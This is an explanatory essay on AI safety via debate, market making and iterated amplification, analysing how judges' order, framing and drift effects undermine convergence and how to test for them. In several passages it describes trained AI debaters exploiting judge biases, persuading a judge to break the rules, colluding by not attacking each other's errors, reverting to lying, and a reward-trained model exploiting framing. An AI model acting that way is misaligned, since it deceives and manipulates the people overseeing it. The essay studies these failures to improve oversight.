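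Speaking order doesn't matter when the arguments are independent pieces of evidence, such as the pros and cons of a car, and the judge gives each argument the same weight wherever it appears. Each argument then adds a fixed amount to the judge's log-odds, a rescaled version of probability. Each side presents its N strongest arguments, and the total is the same in any order. The only error comes from evidence that neither side had time to present. If the judge gives extra weight to the most recent argument, however, the total depends on the order.

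Kovařík and Carey also have a result for questions on which later features matter less and less. Each argument in this version reveals only one binary digit of a feature. If the i-th feature accounts for at most a 1/2ⁱ share of the possible variation L in f, the error after N rounds is at most

$$\frac{L}{2^{\lfloor \sqrt{N} \rfloor}}$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. After 16 rounds, for example, the error is at most L/16. The debate gets close to the truth long before the judge has heard everything, because the question leaves little room for a late surprise.

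Kovařík and Carey leave biased judges to future work, but note that anchoring, the tendency to stick close to the first thing you hear, may give the first speaker an advantage in real debates. Liu and colleagues' result is consistent with this.

### Does the judge's opinion settle?

Irving and colleagues propose a direct test of the third kind of convergence, in which the developer asks for the judge's opinion after various statements in the debate. By the final statement, further argument should no longer change the judge's mind. If each new statement still makes the judge switch sides at the end, the method is not working.

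The debate about an odd number of switches fails this test, as it should, even though its judge is unbiased. Passing is weaker evidence than failing. A judge who decides after the opening speech and ignores the rest passes because their opinion is settled, but such judges would give the first speaker an advantage. The judge who stays sure that not all the switches are on also passes, despite being wrong.

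In one setting, we can prove that further arguments won't change the judge's decision. If the arguments are independent evidence and each side presents its strongest ones first, no later argument from a side can be stronger than its latest one. Kovařík and Carey use this to bound how far the side that is behind could still move the judge. Once that is not far enough to change the winner, the debate can stop early. The bound again assumes a judge who adds up evidence consistently.

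Experiments with debates of different lengths do not show whether judges make up their minds early. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found that extra rounds did not help debate, though they did help consultancy, in which a single AI advises the judge. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* likewise found no improvement with more turns. Accuracy would stay flat if judges made up their minds early, but also if they kept changing sides and were wrong as often at the end as before. An experimenter has to record judges' opinions during the debate to tell which is happening.

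### When the judge changes during training

Backward induction shows that best play exists, but training still has to find it. Irving and colleagues knew of no theory showing that self-play, in which a system learns by competing against itself, stably converges to best play. They describe a possible cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest and, with no lies left to expose, lose the ability to expose them. One debater then goes back to lying and wins for a while. Training against a pool of earlier opponents sometimes prevents this. However, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) shows that self-play can at least move debaters in a useful direction.

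Game theorists have firmer results for simpler games. A *no-regret* learner does about as well over time as the best single strategy would have done in hindsight. When two such learners play the same zero-sum game repeatedly, the average of their past play approaches an equilibrium, but their current play may move away from it, as Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2023) note in *On the Convergence of No-Regret Learning Dynamics in Time-Varying Games*. This is a problem for debate because a developer normally deploys the latest version of a network, not the average of all its past versions.

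These classical results also assume a fixed game, and Anagnostides and colleagues call them "of little use beyond static games". History effects change the game. In the format where the side that says yes opens, the system learned to deny every claim when the judge favored the last speaker by 0.15. After months of debates, the same judge might grow suspicious of last-minute points and favor the first speaker by 0.15 instead. Saying yes would then win 75% of the time when yes was true and 55% when it was false, so the system would learn to affirm every claim. Honesty would be the best strategy only during the transition, while the order effect was smaller than the 0.10 advantage of arguing for the truth.

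Theorists can recover some guarantees if the game changes slowly enough. *No-Regret Learning in Time-Varying Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gives an algorithm whose guarantees depend on how much the payoffs vary. Anagnostides and colleagues study optimistic gradient descent, which uses the latest payoffs to anticipate the next ones. They prove that play is close to equilibrium in almost every round if the total variation of the games grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Their measure of variation includes changes in the payoffs and movement of the approximate equilibria. It uses approximate equilibria because a tiny change in payoffs can move an exact equilibrium a long way. *Multi-agent online learning in time-varying games* (2018) makes a similar distinction between games that approach a limit and games that never stop changing.

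Whether a judge meets this condition depends on whether the judge's drift ends. A judge who learns the job over the first few hundred debates and then levels off changes by a limited total amount. A judge who gets tired every afternoon changes by the same amount every day, so the total grows in proportion to the number of debates and the condition fails. Even the first judge fits the theory only loosely, because Anagnostides and colleagues assume that each learner sees how all its strategies would have done in every round, while a debate produces only one verdict on one transcript.

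To save human time, Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the judge's verdicts and letting it decide most debates. If the developer freezes that model, the game again stays the same from one debate to the next. But the model averages over the judge's moods and habits during data collection, and each retraining changes the game.

### A judge who trusts the debaters

A judge can also develop an order effect through experience. Abram Demski (2020), in *How should AI debate be judged?*, considers a judge who rules for the side that seems more likely to be right. If training has worked, the debater who answers first usually tells the truth, because it gets to choose first and the second debater has to defend a different answer. A judge who notices this begins each debate trusting the first speaker.

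Suppose that exposing a real flaw multiplies the odds against an answer by nine. A judge who initially gave the answer a 50% chance of being right now gives it 10%, so the critic wins. A judge who started at 99% still gives it 92%, so the critic loses despite having found a real flaw. Training then stops rewarding the critic for finding flaws and the first debater for avoiding them. The judge's trust was justified when it formed, but it removes the incentive that made the debater trustworthy. The judge may not notice, because when debate is used as intended, nobody has an independent way to check the answers.

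Making the judge distrust unverified claims does not solve the problem. Demski imagines a judge who can add only two numbers at a time and has to decide the sum of a long list. The honest debater should split the list and state the sum of each half, as in the prime-counting debate. But a distrustful judge sees one or two sums that check out and many that are unverified, which is not enough to establish the total. Splitting the list therefore gains the debater nothing and gives the opponent more claims to attack.

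Paul Christiano replied in the same discussion that the judge should rely on the opponent's incentives. If neither side challenges a statement, the judge assumes that the debater who made it could have defended it in a debate of the remaining length. If the sides disagree about a subclaim, they debate that subclaim, and its outcome decides the whole debate. An unchallenged sum is credible because the opponent could have won by attacking it if it were wrong. This assumption is false early in training, when debaters miss easy challenges, and Christiano called it an open research question how much a judge may infer from the lack of a challenge late in training. He did not think that the lack of more precise instructions was the main obstacle at the time.

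Other participants wanted to remove the reason for trusting one side. Vanessa Kosoy suggested assigning one debater to argue yes and the other to argue no in advance, so that the first speaker is no more likely to be right than the second. This works for questions with a known list of answers. For open questions, Demski suggested hiding from the judge which debater answered first, but worried that the debaters would start arguing about who did.

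Demski later proposed a different scoring rule in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* (2020). After each turn, the judge evaluates the new contribution, assuming that nobody will defeat it. A speaker earns one point for an apparently decisive answer to the previous argument, and the other side loses two. A good objection therefore earns a point even against a debater with an excellent record. The debate ends at random or when nobody has more to say, so neither side can plan around a known last turn. However, the points no longer sum to zero. Each successful attack lowers the combined score by one, so two debaters who could coordinate would do better by not attacking each other's mistakes.

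These replies all depend on a judge who follows the rules. *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won't answer your question* argues that very capable debaters could persuade the judge to break them. Suppose the question is what 2 + 2 equals. Alice says 4. Bob describes an urgent way to make the world safer and argues that rewarding him will do more good than rewarding Alice's answer. A judge who cares about consequences may agree. Backward induction still applies, because Bob's plea is part of the transcript and p assigns that transcript a probability like any other. But p now describes how the judge responds to the best available persuasion, which may have little to do with the instructions or the question.

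### Market making

If opinions swing during a debate, a developer could train on where they end up instead of on who won. Evan Hubinger proposed this in *AI safety via market making* (2020). For a yes-or-no question, the method has four steps:

1. A model M predicts the probability that the judge will give to yes at the end of the process.
2. A second model, Adv, writes an argument intended to move the judge as far as possible from that prediction.
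3. M takes the argument into account and predicts again. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until M's predictions stop changing.
4. The judge reads all of Adv's arguments and gives a final probability, which M trains to predict.

The developer then discards Adv and uses M to answer questions. M's prediction is like a market price, and Adv is like a trader who profits by moving it. Hubinger reasons that if the prediction has stopped moving, no remaining argument would change it much, so it estimates what the judge would believe after hearing everything relevant. He calls this a *reflective equilibrium*.

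Such an end point exists if there are finitely many arguments and the judge's belief depends only on which of them the judge has heard. Once the judge has heard them all, the belief stops changing, and it is the same whatever order they came in.

If the order of arguments affects the judge, there may be several end points. A judge who hears argument A and then B might finish at 70%, while the same judge hearing B and then A finishes at 40%. Both beliefs are stable because no arguments remain. M learns to predict the belief that results from the order Adv chooses, and Adv chooses for the largest immediate effect.

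The judge's belief may also never settle. For example, a judge might follow whichever argument came last, moving to 80% after an argument for yes and to 30% after an argument for no. Adv can then keep the belief moving by restating old arguments in new words. If M has to predict before it knows which argument will come last, Adv does best by keeping the two equally likely, and M's best prediction is then 55%. M's prediction can therefore hold steady at 55% although the judge never believes 55%, so a steady prediction does not prove that the judge has settled.

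A commenter on the post raises a related worry about training. Once M always predicts the right final answer, Adv gets no reward, so it may do better by making its arguments unpredictable. The commenter gives the example of a judge who must estimate how many of a huge number of coins came up heads but can look at only a few. Revealing a random coin always moves the estimate a little, so Adv keeps getting reward as long as M cannot predict which coin comes next. Hubinger replies that Adv should be *myopic*, meaning that it optimizes only its next effect on the current M and does not hold back information to influence how M learns. The commenter doubts that the training procedure would produce this myopia, and the two do not reach agreement.

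*From Competition to Coordination* (2025) applies market making to groups of language models and describes prices converging to the models' collective belief through repeated trading. With a human judge, convergence also depends on whether the judge's belief stops changing.

An end point can also be stable and wrong. Hubinger accepts that false arguments might convince the judge more than true ones, even after the judge has heard every counterargument. To make the method more powerful, Hubinger would let Adv cite M's predictions as evidence, which again raises the problem of whether those predictions can be trusted. In the commenter's example, Adv supports the false equation "8 − 5 = 2" by citing M's prediction that 2 + 5 = 8, and supports "2 + 5 = 8" by citing M's prediction that 8 − 5 = 2. With longer equations, a judge might be able to check that each claim follows from the other but not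 that either is true. Each error would then keep the other from being corrected. Hubinger's method avoids this if every argument refers only to simpler questions, down to ones the judge can check, but outside arithmetic it is often unclear which question is simpler.

Some questions also take too long to settle. Another commenter asks what M would have done with the question "Is liberal democracy a good idea?" if the judge had been an educated person in 1690. People have argued about it ever since and still disagree. If the developer stops after a fixed number of arguments, M learns to predict an opinion that is still changing and depends largely on the judge's background. Hubinger would instead train only until opinions converge, but says that nobody knows how M would then handle a question that takes longer to settle than any in its training.

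## What a context-sensitive human does to iterated amplification

In iterated amplification, the human judge splits a question into subquestions, words them, reads the answers and combines them, and the model X learns to reproduce the result. A framing effect at one step can therefore change the text of the next query as well as the answer to the current one.

### HCH as an equation

In HCH, the ideal behind amplification, a person consults a machine that answers as they would with its help. Let f(q) be the machine's answer to question q, and let H(q, f) be the person's answer to q when the machine answers according to f. The definition in Paul Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018) then becomes an equation:

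$$f(q) = H(q, f) \quad \text{for every question } q$$

The unknown f appears on both sides of the equation. A solution is a *fixed point*, which means that a person given a machine that answers according to f will also answer according to f.

A depth limit removes the circularity. Let f₀(q) be the person's answer with no machine at all, and define each further level from the one below it:

$$f_{n+1}(q) = H(q, f_n)$$

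If H is a fixed function, every question has exactly one answer at each depth. The same holds if a budget limits the tree instead of a depth. In *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, by the research organization Ought, the whole tree may make at most n calls to people, and each person passes part of the remaining budget to each subquestion. HCH is the limiting case where n has no bound.

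Without a limit, the equation can have many solutions or none. If the person passes every question to the machine unchanged and repeats its answer, the equation becomes f(q) = f(q), which any answers satisfy. If the person instead gives the opposite of the machine's answer to a yes-or-no question, no answer satisfies the equation.

Richard_Kennaway suggested in a comment on Christiano's post that the person should only ask the machine questions that are "smaller", in some well-ordered sense, than the one being answered. Every chain of questions then ends at one the person answers alone, and the equation has exactly one solution, which you can build up from the smallest questions. Counting primes meets this condition because each range is shorter than the one before.

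Another commenter, cousin_it, objected that HCH probably has many fixed points and that some might be weird. One example was a "universal answer" that brainwashes its reader into giving the same answer. If the person always consults the machine before replying, a machine that returns this text to every question satisfies the equation just as a sensible machine does. Christiano agreed that specifying H does not determine HCH unless the queries are well-founded, meaning that every chain of them ends. He wrote that if a bad solution exists, someone has to rule it out, and that he would not count on a method magically finding the right one.

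A brainwashing text can produce a bad fixed point, but that is an unusual case. More ordinarily, the guarantee of a single solution can be lost when a person who finds a question confusing asks the machine the same thing in other words, because neither wording is smaller than the other.

### Two wordings in a loop

Suppose Q is "Does this study have a clear flaw?" and Q′ is "Is it wrong to say that this study has no clear flaw?" They have the same correct answer. When asked Q, the person consults the machine on Q′, loses count of the negatives and reverses the answer. When asked Q′, the person consults the machine on Q and correctly repeats the answer. A fixed point would need

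$$f(Q) = \text{not } f(Q'), \qquad f(Q') = f(Q)$$

Together these say that f(Q) is the opposite of itself, so no fixed point exists. If training starts from a model that says yes to both, and each round copies the person's answers exactly, the answers go around in a cycle of four:

| Round | Answer to Q | Answer to Q′ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No |
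| 4 | Yes | Yes |

With a depth limit, amplification still gives one answer at each depth, but the answer depends on where the developer stops and never converges as the depth increases. The answer to Q is no at depths 1 and 2 and yes at depths 3 and 4.

Allowing random answers restores a solution. Let x be the probability of yes to Q and y the probability of yes to Q′. Then x = 1 − y and y = x, so both must be one half. More generally, if there are finitely many questions and answers and the person's answer probabilities vary continuously with the machine's, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees at least one probabilistic fixed point, though not necessarily a useful one.

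Gradual training brings the model to the coin flip, which exact copying never reaches unless it starts there. If the model's probabilities move a tenth of the way toward the person's latest answers each round, their distance from one half shrinks by about 9% a round. A developer would then see the model give the study a 50% chance of having a clear flaw, which looks like honest uncertainty even though nobody in the loop has examined the study.

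Correcting the slip doesn't fully repair the loop. If the person repeats the answer in both directions, "yes to both" and "no to both" are both fixed points, and the starting model determines which one results. The person is now consistent, but the answer still doesn't depend on the study. For that, someone has to read the study instead of rewording the question. A commenter, Vaniver, suggested passing down the whole chain of earlier questions, which would let a copy of the person notice that the questions are repeating.

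### Where context enters

Context can affect the person's work at each step, even when every chain of questions ends. Christiano and colleagues' example of comparing two transit designs can illustrate this.

The wording of Q can change how the person splits it. The person may ask about usefulness, cost and risk when Q is which design is better, but only about risk when Q is which design is less likely to fail. The copies further down the tree can't restore the missing questions, because each sees only its own piece. Ought warns that a bad decomposition near the top can spoil the overall answer even if everyone below does good work.

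Splitting a task more finely doesn't necessarily help. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) divided the work of determining value-added tax among AI agents in several ways. With one agent doing everything, 49 runs failed, and 30 of those first went wrong in deciding which jurisdiction applied. With the finest split, 46 runs failed. Only 6 of those first went wrong over jurisdiction, but 39 first went wrong at the last step, where one agent had to reconcile the other agents' results. This was a small pilot with AI models, but the person at the top of an amplification tree has the same job as that last agent.

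Next, the person has to word each subquestion. A copy who is asked "What is wrong with the second design?" will probably find something wrong, because the question presupposes it. The copy then passes the answer up the tree as a fact about the design, without the wording that produced it.

Other material in the query can also affect the answer. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave AI models pairs of unrelated mathematics problems. Across four models, success on the second problem averaged 36.2% when the prompt omitted the first problem's answer and 57.2% when the prompt included it, although that answer was no help in solving the second problem. The prompts also gave different instructions, so the extra answer may not have caused the improvement. Either way, changing the prompt raised the success rate on the same problem by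 21 points.

Finally, the order in which the person reads the answers may affect their judgment. Someone who hears first that a design is expensive may treat its benefits as excuses. Christiano and colleagues let the person choose each subquestion after seeing the previous answer, so the order can also affect what the person asks next. Ought considers having the person write a simple program in advance to combine the answers. Ought's aim is to avoid giving people extra thinking time, but this could also reduce order effects, since a program that adds up costs gets the same total in any order. It only works where the person can state the rule for combining the answers.

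### What the model learns from mixed contexts

X trains on pairs of questions and answers, which do not record whether the person was tired, which subanswer came first or what the person had just been reading. If the person answers yes to a question in 70% of contexts and no in the rest, a well-trained X gives yes a probability of 70%. If the developer samples from X, its answers will be inconsistent too. Always taking the most likely answer makes X output yes every time, which hides the person's inconsistency without resolving it.

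Mixing can also create errors that no single context would produce. Suppose design A costs $100 million to build and $40 million to maintain, and design B costs $110 million to build and $50 million to maintain. On some days the person takes "cost" to include maintenance, and on other days they don't. A is cheaper either way. But if X answers "What does A cost?" and "What does B cost?" separately, and each answer includes maintenance half the time, then a quarter of the time X includes maintenance for A but not for B. The person then compares $140 million with $110 million and wrongly picks B.

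Each cost figure is correct under one meaning of the word, so checking the answers one at a time would not reveal the mistake. Ought describes this kind of failure, in which everyone acts sensibly on the part they can see but nobody sees the whole tree. It proposes a command that turns the entire tree into an object that further copies of the person can inspect, but adds that reasoning about such a large object may be as hard as the original problem.

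The developer can inspect the decomposition tree only during training, because Christiano and colleagues discard it afterward. X may reach its answers by a completely different route, so a leading question in the tree can still affect those answers even if X keeps no trace of the question itself.

The person's habits also change during training, from ignoring X's early nonsense to trusting its later answers. Christiano and colleagues continually update H′, the model that predicts the person's choices, because X's answers keep changing. If early records of the person's choices stay in the training data, H′ learns a mixture of the two habits and may keep ignoring good answers.

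### Errors over 127 steps

Splitting a question in two, and each part in two again, for six rounds gives 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 64 = 127 steps. Suppose the final answer is right only if every step is right, and each step goes wrong 2% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of at least one error is

$$1 - 0.98^{127} \approx 92\%$$

The developer could ask three copies of the person at each step and take the majority answer. If each copy errs 2% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority errs about 0.12% of the time. But suppose half of each copy's errors come from a framing that misleads all three. Then all three err together in 1% of steps, and voting cannot correct them.

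| Method at each step | Error per step | Chance that the final answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 2% | 92% |
| Majority of three, independent errors | 0.12% | 14% |
| Majority of three, half the error from a shared framing | 1.03% | 73% |

Adding more copies barely helps in the last case. The shared 1% alone gives a 72% chance of failure, however many people vote.

Errors shared between steps have the opposite effect. If the 2% error rate came from bad days that ruined every step of 2% of runs and left the other runs perfect, the final answer would be wrong only 2% of the time. So the average error rate per step is not enough to predict how often the tree's final answer will be wrong. A developer also needs to know whether errors cluster within a run, and whether they cluster among the copies that vote on the same step.

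The calculation is too pessimistic for real questions, because a careful person may notice that a subanswer is absurd. But Bowkis and colleagues point out that current protocols assume a single person can judge each subtask clearly and correctly, while experts may disagree even about the parts of a hard research question. Decomposition is still useful if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues call it an open question how far this is true of alignment research.

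When errors are independent, voting can keep very large trees reliable. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had a small language model solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each proposed move came from a fresh copy of the model that saw only the current position, the previous move and the overall strategy. The system sampled proposals until one was three votes ahead of every other. It made no wrong moves. Under the same voting rule, the 127-step tree with an independent 2% chance of error at each step would fail about 0.1% of the time.

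Before running the full puzzle, Meyerson and colleagues tested whether errors were independent. In two runs over the same 10,000 sampled steps, no step went wrong twice. Yet in the full puzzle a few steps had much higher error rates than the others for no apparent reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. Discarding badly formatted or very long replies reduced these repeated errors, and Meyerson and colleagues suggest also paraphrasing the prompt. Their puzzle had one correct move at each step and a strategy fixed in advance, so it provides little evidence about steps that require judgment.

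On less mechanical tasks, models share many more errors. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) uses a standard formula for how many independent votes N correlated votes are worth, where r is the average correlation between their errors:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N - 1)\,r}$$

In the shared-framing example r is about 0.5, so three votes count as only 1.5 independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine AI judges counted as about two. Rewording the prompt for all nine hardly changed this, so the result was not due to one unlucky wording. Using models from different companies may not help much either, since *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found their errors about as correlated as those of models from the same company. This matters for amplification because H′ is also a model and produces most of the training data. The correlation between human judges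 could be higher or lower.

Giving each voter a different wording makes the outcome more stable, but not always more accurate. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) took a majority vote over ten rewordings of the same labeling task. Its measure of agreement rose to 0.95, but the paper cautions that voting does not necessarily improve correctness. In *Model Capability Dominates*, telling each voter to try a different strategy on competition mathematics problems did not improve the results.

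Checking each answer and retrying after a rejection has a similar limit. Liu, Wang and colleagues prove a bound for a chain of N steps where each step allows up to R attempts. Suppose the check rejects an attempt with probability at most b, and at most a fraction a of the answers that pass are wrong. Then

$$\Pr(\text{every step is right}) \ge \left[(1 - b^R)(1 - a)\right]^N$$

More attempts reduce the chance of running out of tries, but they don't reduce a, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. To guarantee a 90% chance of success over 127 steps, that share can be at most about 0.08%. A framing that misleads the person who answers will often mislead the person who checks, and then the wrong answer passes on the first attempt.

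### Reliability and security amplification

In 2016 Christiano distinguished two problems with this kind of voting. *Reliability amplification* is meant to make an agent that usually behaves well fail less often. *Security amplification* is meant to make the inputs on which the agent fails harder to find. For a context-sensitive judge, moods and other random influences are mostly a reliability problem, while a framing that misleads every copy is a security problem.

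In Christiano's model of reliability, each copy of the agent is bad with probability ε, whatever the question, and otherwise good. Three copies discuss the task, each proposes an action, and they vote for the proposals they approve of. The system picks at random among the proposals with the most votes. If the good copies always recognize each other's proposals, the system fails only when at least two copies are bad, which happens with probability about 3ε².

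Voting has to remove errors faster than amplification adds them. Suppose each new level of amplification relies on ten calls to the level below, and any bad call ruins the result. An error rate of 0.1% then becomes about 1%, and voting cuts it to 0.03%, which is lower than the initial rate. But an error rate of 1% becomes about 10%, which voting cuts only to about 3%, and the next level is worse still. In this example, reliability improves only if the initial error rate is below about 0.33%.

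The case for voting depends on several assumptions. The most important here is that failures do not depend on the question. If a particular wording misleads each copy 60% of the time, a majority of three is wrong 65% of the time, so voting makes an error on that question more likely. The good copies must also be able to agree. Christiano gives the example of 99 good answers and one bad answer, with each copy choosing at random. If the good copies cannot recognize each other's answers as good, voting can't push the error rate below 1%. Finally, no bad copy can be so much cleverer than the others that it can sway their vote.

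Christiano proposed *meta-execution* as a security measure. Nobody reads the whole input. Instead, each copy of the person sees a short message with pointers to further messages and decides which to open. In the contract example, the verdict on some clauses depended on whether the query mentioned the 97 contracts without a dispute or the 3 with one. Under meta-execution, one copy could extract the number of disputes, and another could decide whether 3 in 100 is too many. Both versions would then lead to the same final query and get the same verdict.

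The final query still has to be worded in some way, though, and "3 in 100 caused a dispute" is the wording that made the judge reject the clause. With meta-execution, the judge now makes that error consistently. Christiano also suggested asking about random variants of an input.

Security amplification assumes that the person starts out fairly hard to mislead, since it can do little if random inputs often cause failures. It also assumes that people can evaluate an argument in pieces without losing what makes it good or bad, and that each round multiplies the difficulty of an attack. Christiano worried about an argument that convinces the person, still convinces them when they examine an outline of their reasoning, and continues to do so at every further level. No number of rounds would protect against such an argument, although he was unsure whether it should be called misleading. He later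 added that meta-execution cannot work on its own, but he still found the basic approach plausible.

### No opponent

In the contract debate, Bob wins every time by choosing the wording. In the simplest form of amplification, nobody has a motive to choose the wording that way. Suppose the person checks all the clauses, including the ten that fail under the unfavorable wording, and happens to use that wording 5% of the time. The chance of wrongly rejecting at least one clause is about 40%. If the person asks about each clause three times, wording the question afresh each time, and takes the majority answer, the chance falls to about 7%.

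This protection depends on how X is trained. Christiano and colleagues trained X by imitation, but they expect many important applications to instead learn a reward from the amplified answers and train X to maximize it. Any phrasing that wins the person's approval would then raise X's reward, so X could learn to exploit the person's susceptibility to framing much as a debater would.

An opponent can also help expose bad framings. If the person habitually asks "What is wrong with the second design?", every copy does too, and none has a reason to object. A debater defending the second design would benefit from pointing out that the question is loaded. Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to ask subquestions that reveal inconsistencies in the answers. That model could ask both Q and Q′ and show the person that the answers conflict. But a questioner rewarded for every conflict would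 also learn to ask double negatives, because confusing questions can make even a well-informed model contradict itself.

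## Testing a judge for order and framing effects, and rules of play that limit them

A developer can measure how inconsistent a judge is before relying on the judge's verdicts. People sometimes answer the same question differently when asked again, so the first test has to measure this random variation. Otherwise, a developer who swaps the order of the speakers and sees a quarter of the verdicts change cannot tell whether the order had any effect.

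### A baseline of random variation

In the first test, the judge answers the same query twice, with enough other cases in between to forget the first answer. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, asked survey respondents to choose between two options, such as two political candidates, and repeated the question word for word after a few similar ones. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23% of people changed their answer. If they had flipped a coin each time, about 50% would have changed it.

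If a judge says yes with probability p and the answers are independent, the chance that two answers differ is

$$2p(1-p)$$

because the judge can say yes and then no, or no and then yes. A rate of 23% could mean that everyone gives their usual answer about 87% of the time. It could also mean that 46% of people flip a coin and the rest never change their minds. Two answers per person cannot distinguish these possibilities, but ten can. If everyone has a usual answer, about 24% of people will give the same answer all ten times. If some people flip coins and the rest never change, about 54% will.

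Clearer questions may not help much. Jenke and King rewrote four questions from a national election survey to meet modern standards, and people contradicted themselves about as often as before. Only wording far more confusing than normal, such as "Which candidate do you not dislike the most?", clearly made people contradict themselves more. Jenke and King conclude that much of the variation comes from the people rather than the questions. In eight further surveys, they told people which candidate was more likely to be better, usually with a three-in-four chance, and about half the people still gave some of their votes to the other candidate.

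Debate judges may be more consistent than people answering a survey because they have arguments to weigh. But they would probably recognize a repeated debate, whereas none of the 9,472 people in earlier surveys of this design mentioned seeing a repeated question. The developer can wait longer before repeating the debate or give it to a second person, although using a second person means the baseline also includes disagreements between people.

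Repeating a query cannot reveal a framing effect, because two answers still agree if a loaded word pushes both in the same direction. Jenke and King give the example of adding the word "baby" to a question about abortion. The word may produce many more pro-life answers, but they would not expect people to contradict themselves more often if it appears both times.

### Swapping the speaking order

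Next, the developer shows judges the same debate with the speeches in the opposite order. Let p be Alice's chance of winning when she speaks last and q her chance when she speaks first. If the two verdicts are independent, then

$$\Pr(\text{last speaker wins both}) - \Pr(\text{first speaker wins both}) = p(1-q) - q(1-p) = p - q$$

When a debate is run twice with the speaking order swapped, random variation alone makes the last speaker win both versions as often as the first speaker does. If Alice wins 70% of the time when she speaks last and 50% when she speaks first, the last speaker wins both versions 35% of the time and the first speaker wins both 15% of the time. The 20-point difference between those two rates equals the order effect.

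Comparing win rates between the two orders is a much stronger test than counting how many verdicts change after a swap and subtracting the baseline. In the example, 50% of verdicts change after a swap, while an average of 46% change when judges see the same order twice. The excess is always the square of the difference in win rates, (p − q)², so a 20-point effect adds only 4 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that effect at the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs about 90 verdicts in each order if comparing win rates, but about 2,400 swapped pairs and as many repeated ones if comparing rates of change.

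The rate at which verdicts change is still useful when the direction of the order effect varies between questions. If judges favor the last speaker on technical questions and the first speaker on ethical ones, the average win rates may show no effect. The excess changes cannot cancel in this way because the excess for each question is a square, which is never negative.

Swapping the speeches only makes sense if the debaters wrote them simultaneously. In a normal debate, each speech answers the one before it, so the reversed text would be incoherent. The developer has to hold a new debate with the other side opening instead, and any difference in win rates then combines the advantage of replying with the judge's order effect.

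### Paraphrases and earlier cases

To test for framing effects, the developer gives different judges different wordings of the same leaf query. Someone who does not know the verdicts should first confirm that the wordings mean the same thing, because if they don't, judges can correctly give different answers. The calculations for speaking order apply here too, with p and q as the chances of a yes under two wordings. If one wording asks whether a study has a clear flaw and another asks whether it is free of clear flaws, the developer must reverse one set of answers before comparing them.

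A judge that gives the same answer whenever a question is repeated can still change its answer when the question is reworded. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, asked four AI models about moral dilemmas and matters of opinion. The models almost always gave the same answer when a question was repeated in the same words. But the researchers had to discard 155 of their 300 initial questions because at least one model changed its answer to a paraphrase. These models went on to act as debaters, so the result shows that AI models can behave this way but does not measure how judges behave.

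Carro and colleagues reasonably discarded unstable questions because they wanted to know each model's position. A developer testing a judge should keep those questions, because trained debaters will look for them. The test should include queries written by such debaters as well as neutral paraphrases.

To test whether earlier cases affect later verdicts, the developer can randomly assign one group of judges to read several terrible studies and another to read several excellent ones, then have both groups judge the same mediocre study. Placing the same case early in some judges' sessions and late in others' will show the combined effect of fatigue and practice. Jenke and King put the same leading question before both copies of a repeated survey question. It influenced people's answers, but they contradicted themselves about as often as without it. This suggests that the developer should compare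 the verdicts themselves, not just how often they change.

### Opinions during the debate

The last test is to ask for the judge's opinion after each statement. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) did this in debates between people about science fiction stories that the judge had not read but the debaters could quote in short passages. In every round, the judge gave a probability for each of two answers and decided whether to continue, with each extra round slightly lowering their score. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates, compared with 74% when they had a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

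In a third of the debates the judge decided wrongly, the judge had stopped after only one round or immediately after changing their mind. The other side had no chance to respond to the judge's latest reasoning. A developer could require at least one more round after any change of mind, though this would make the debate longer.

As controls, some judges should give a second opinion after a pause with no new statement, to measure how much opinions change at random, and others should give an opinion only at the end, to check whether stating a view early makes people reluctant to abandon it. The developer should also hide the judges' running opinions from the debaters. Michael and colleagues showed debaters the judge's probabilities, which lets a debater see which argument worked on that judge.

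### Experiments with human judges

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people with strong views on COVID-19. Half accepted the scientific consensus and half were skeptical of it. Participants judged factual claims about the disease before and after questioning either two AI debaters or one AI consultant that argued for the right answer half the time. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies.

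*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested 507 people in five conditions, using claims about scientific and technical developments that most people know little about, such as 3D-printed organs. Among the 92 people who answered the same question before and after judging one debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 who talked to a consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

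Debate changed about a quarter of the answers in both experiments, which is close to the 23% who change their answers in surveys with no debate at all. Without a group that simply answered twice, it is impossible to say how many people changed their minds because of the arguments. The direction of the changes is better evidence. Random variation should produce about as many changes from right to wrong as from wrong to right:

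| Format | Experiment | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Rahman and colleagues | 16.5% | 9.6% |
| Debate | *Humans Correct Their Judgments* | 20.7% | 4.3% |
| Consultancy | Rahman and colleagues | 17.6% | 19.0% |
| Consultancy | *Humans Correct Their Judgments* | 20.0% | 22.5% |

Corrections clearly outnumber new mistakes after a debate, but the two are nearly equal in number after a consultancy, as they would be if people answered at random or followed an adviser who was right half the time.

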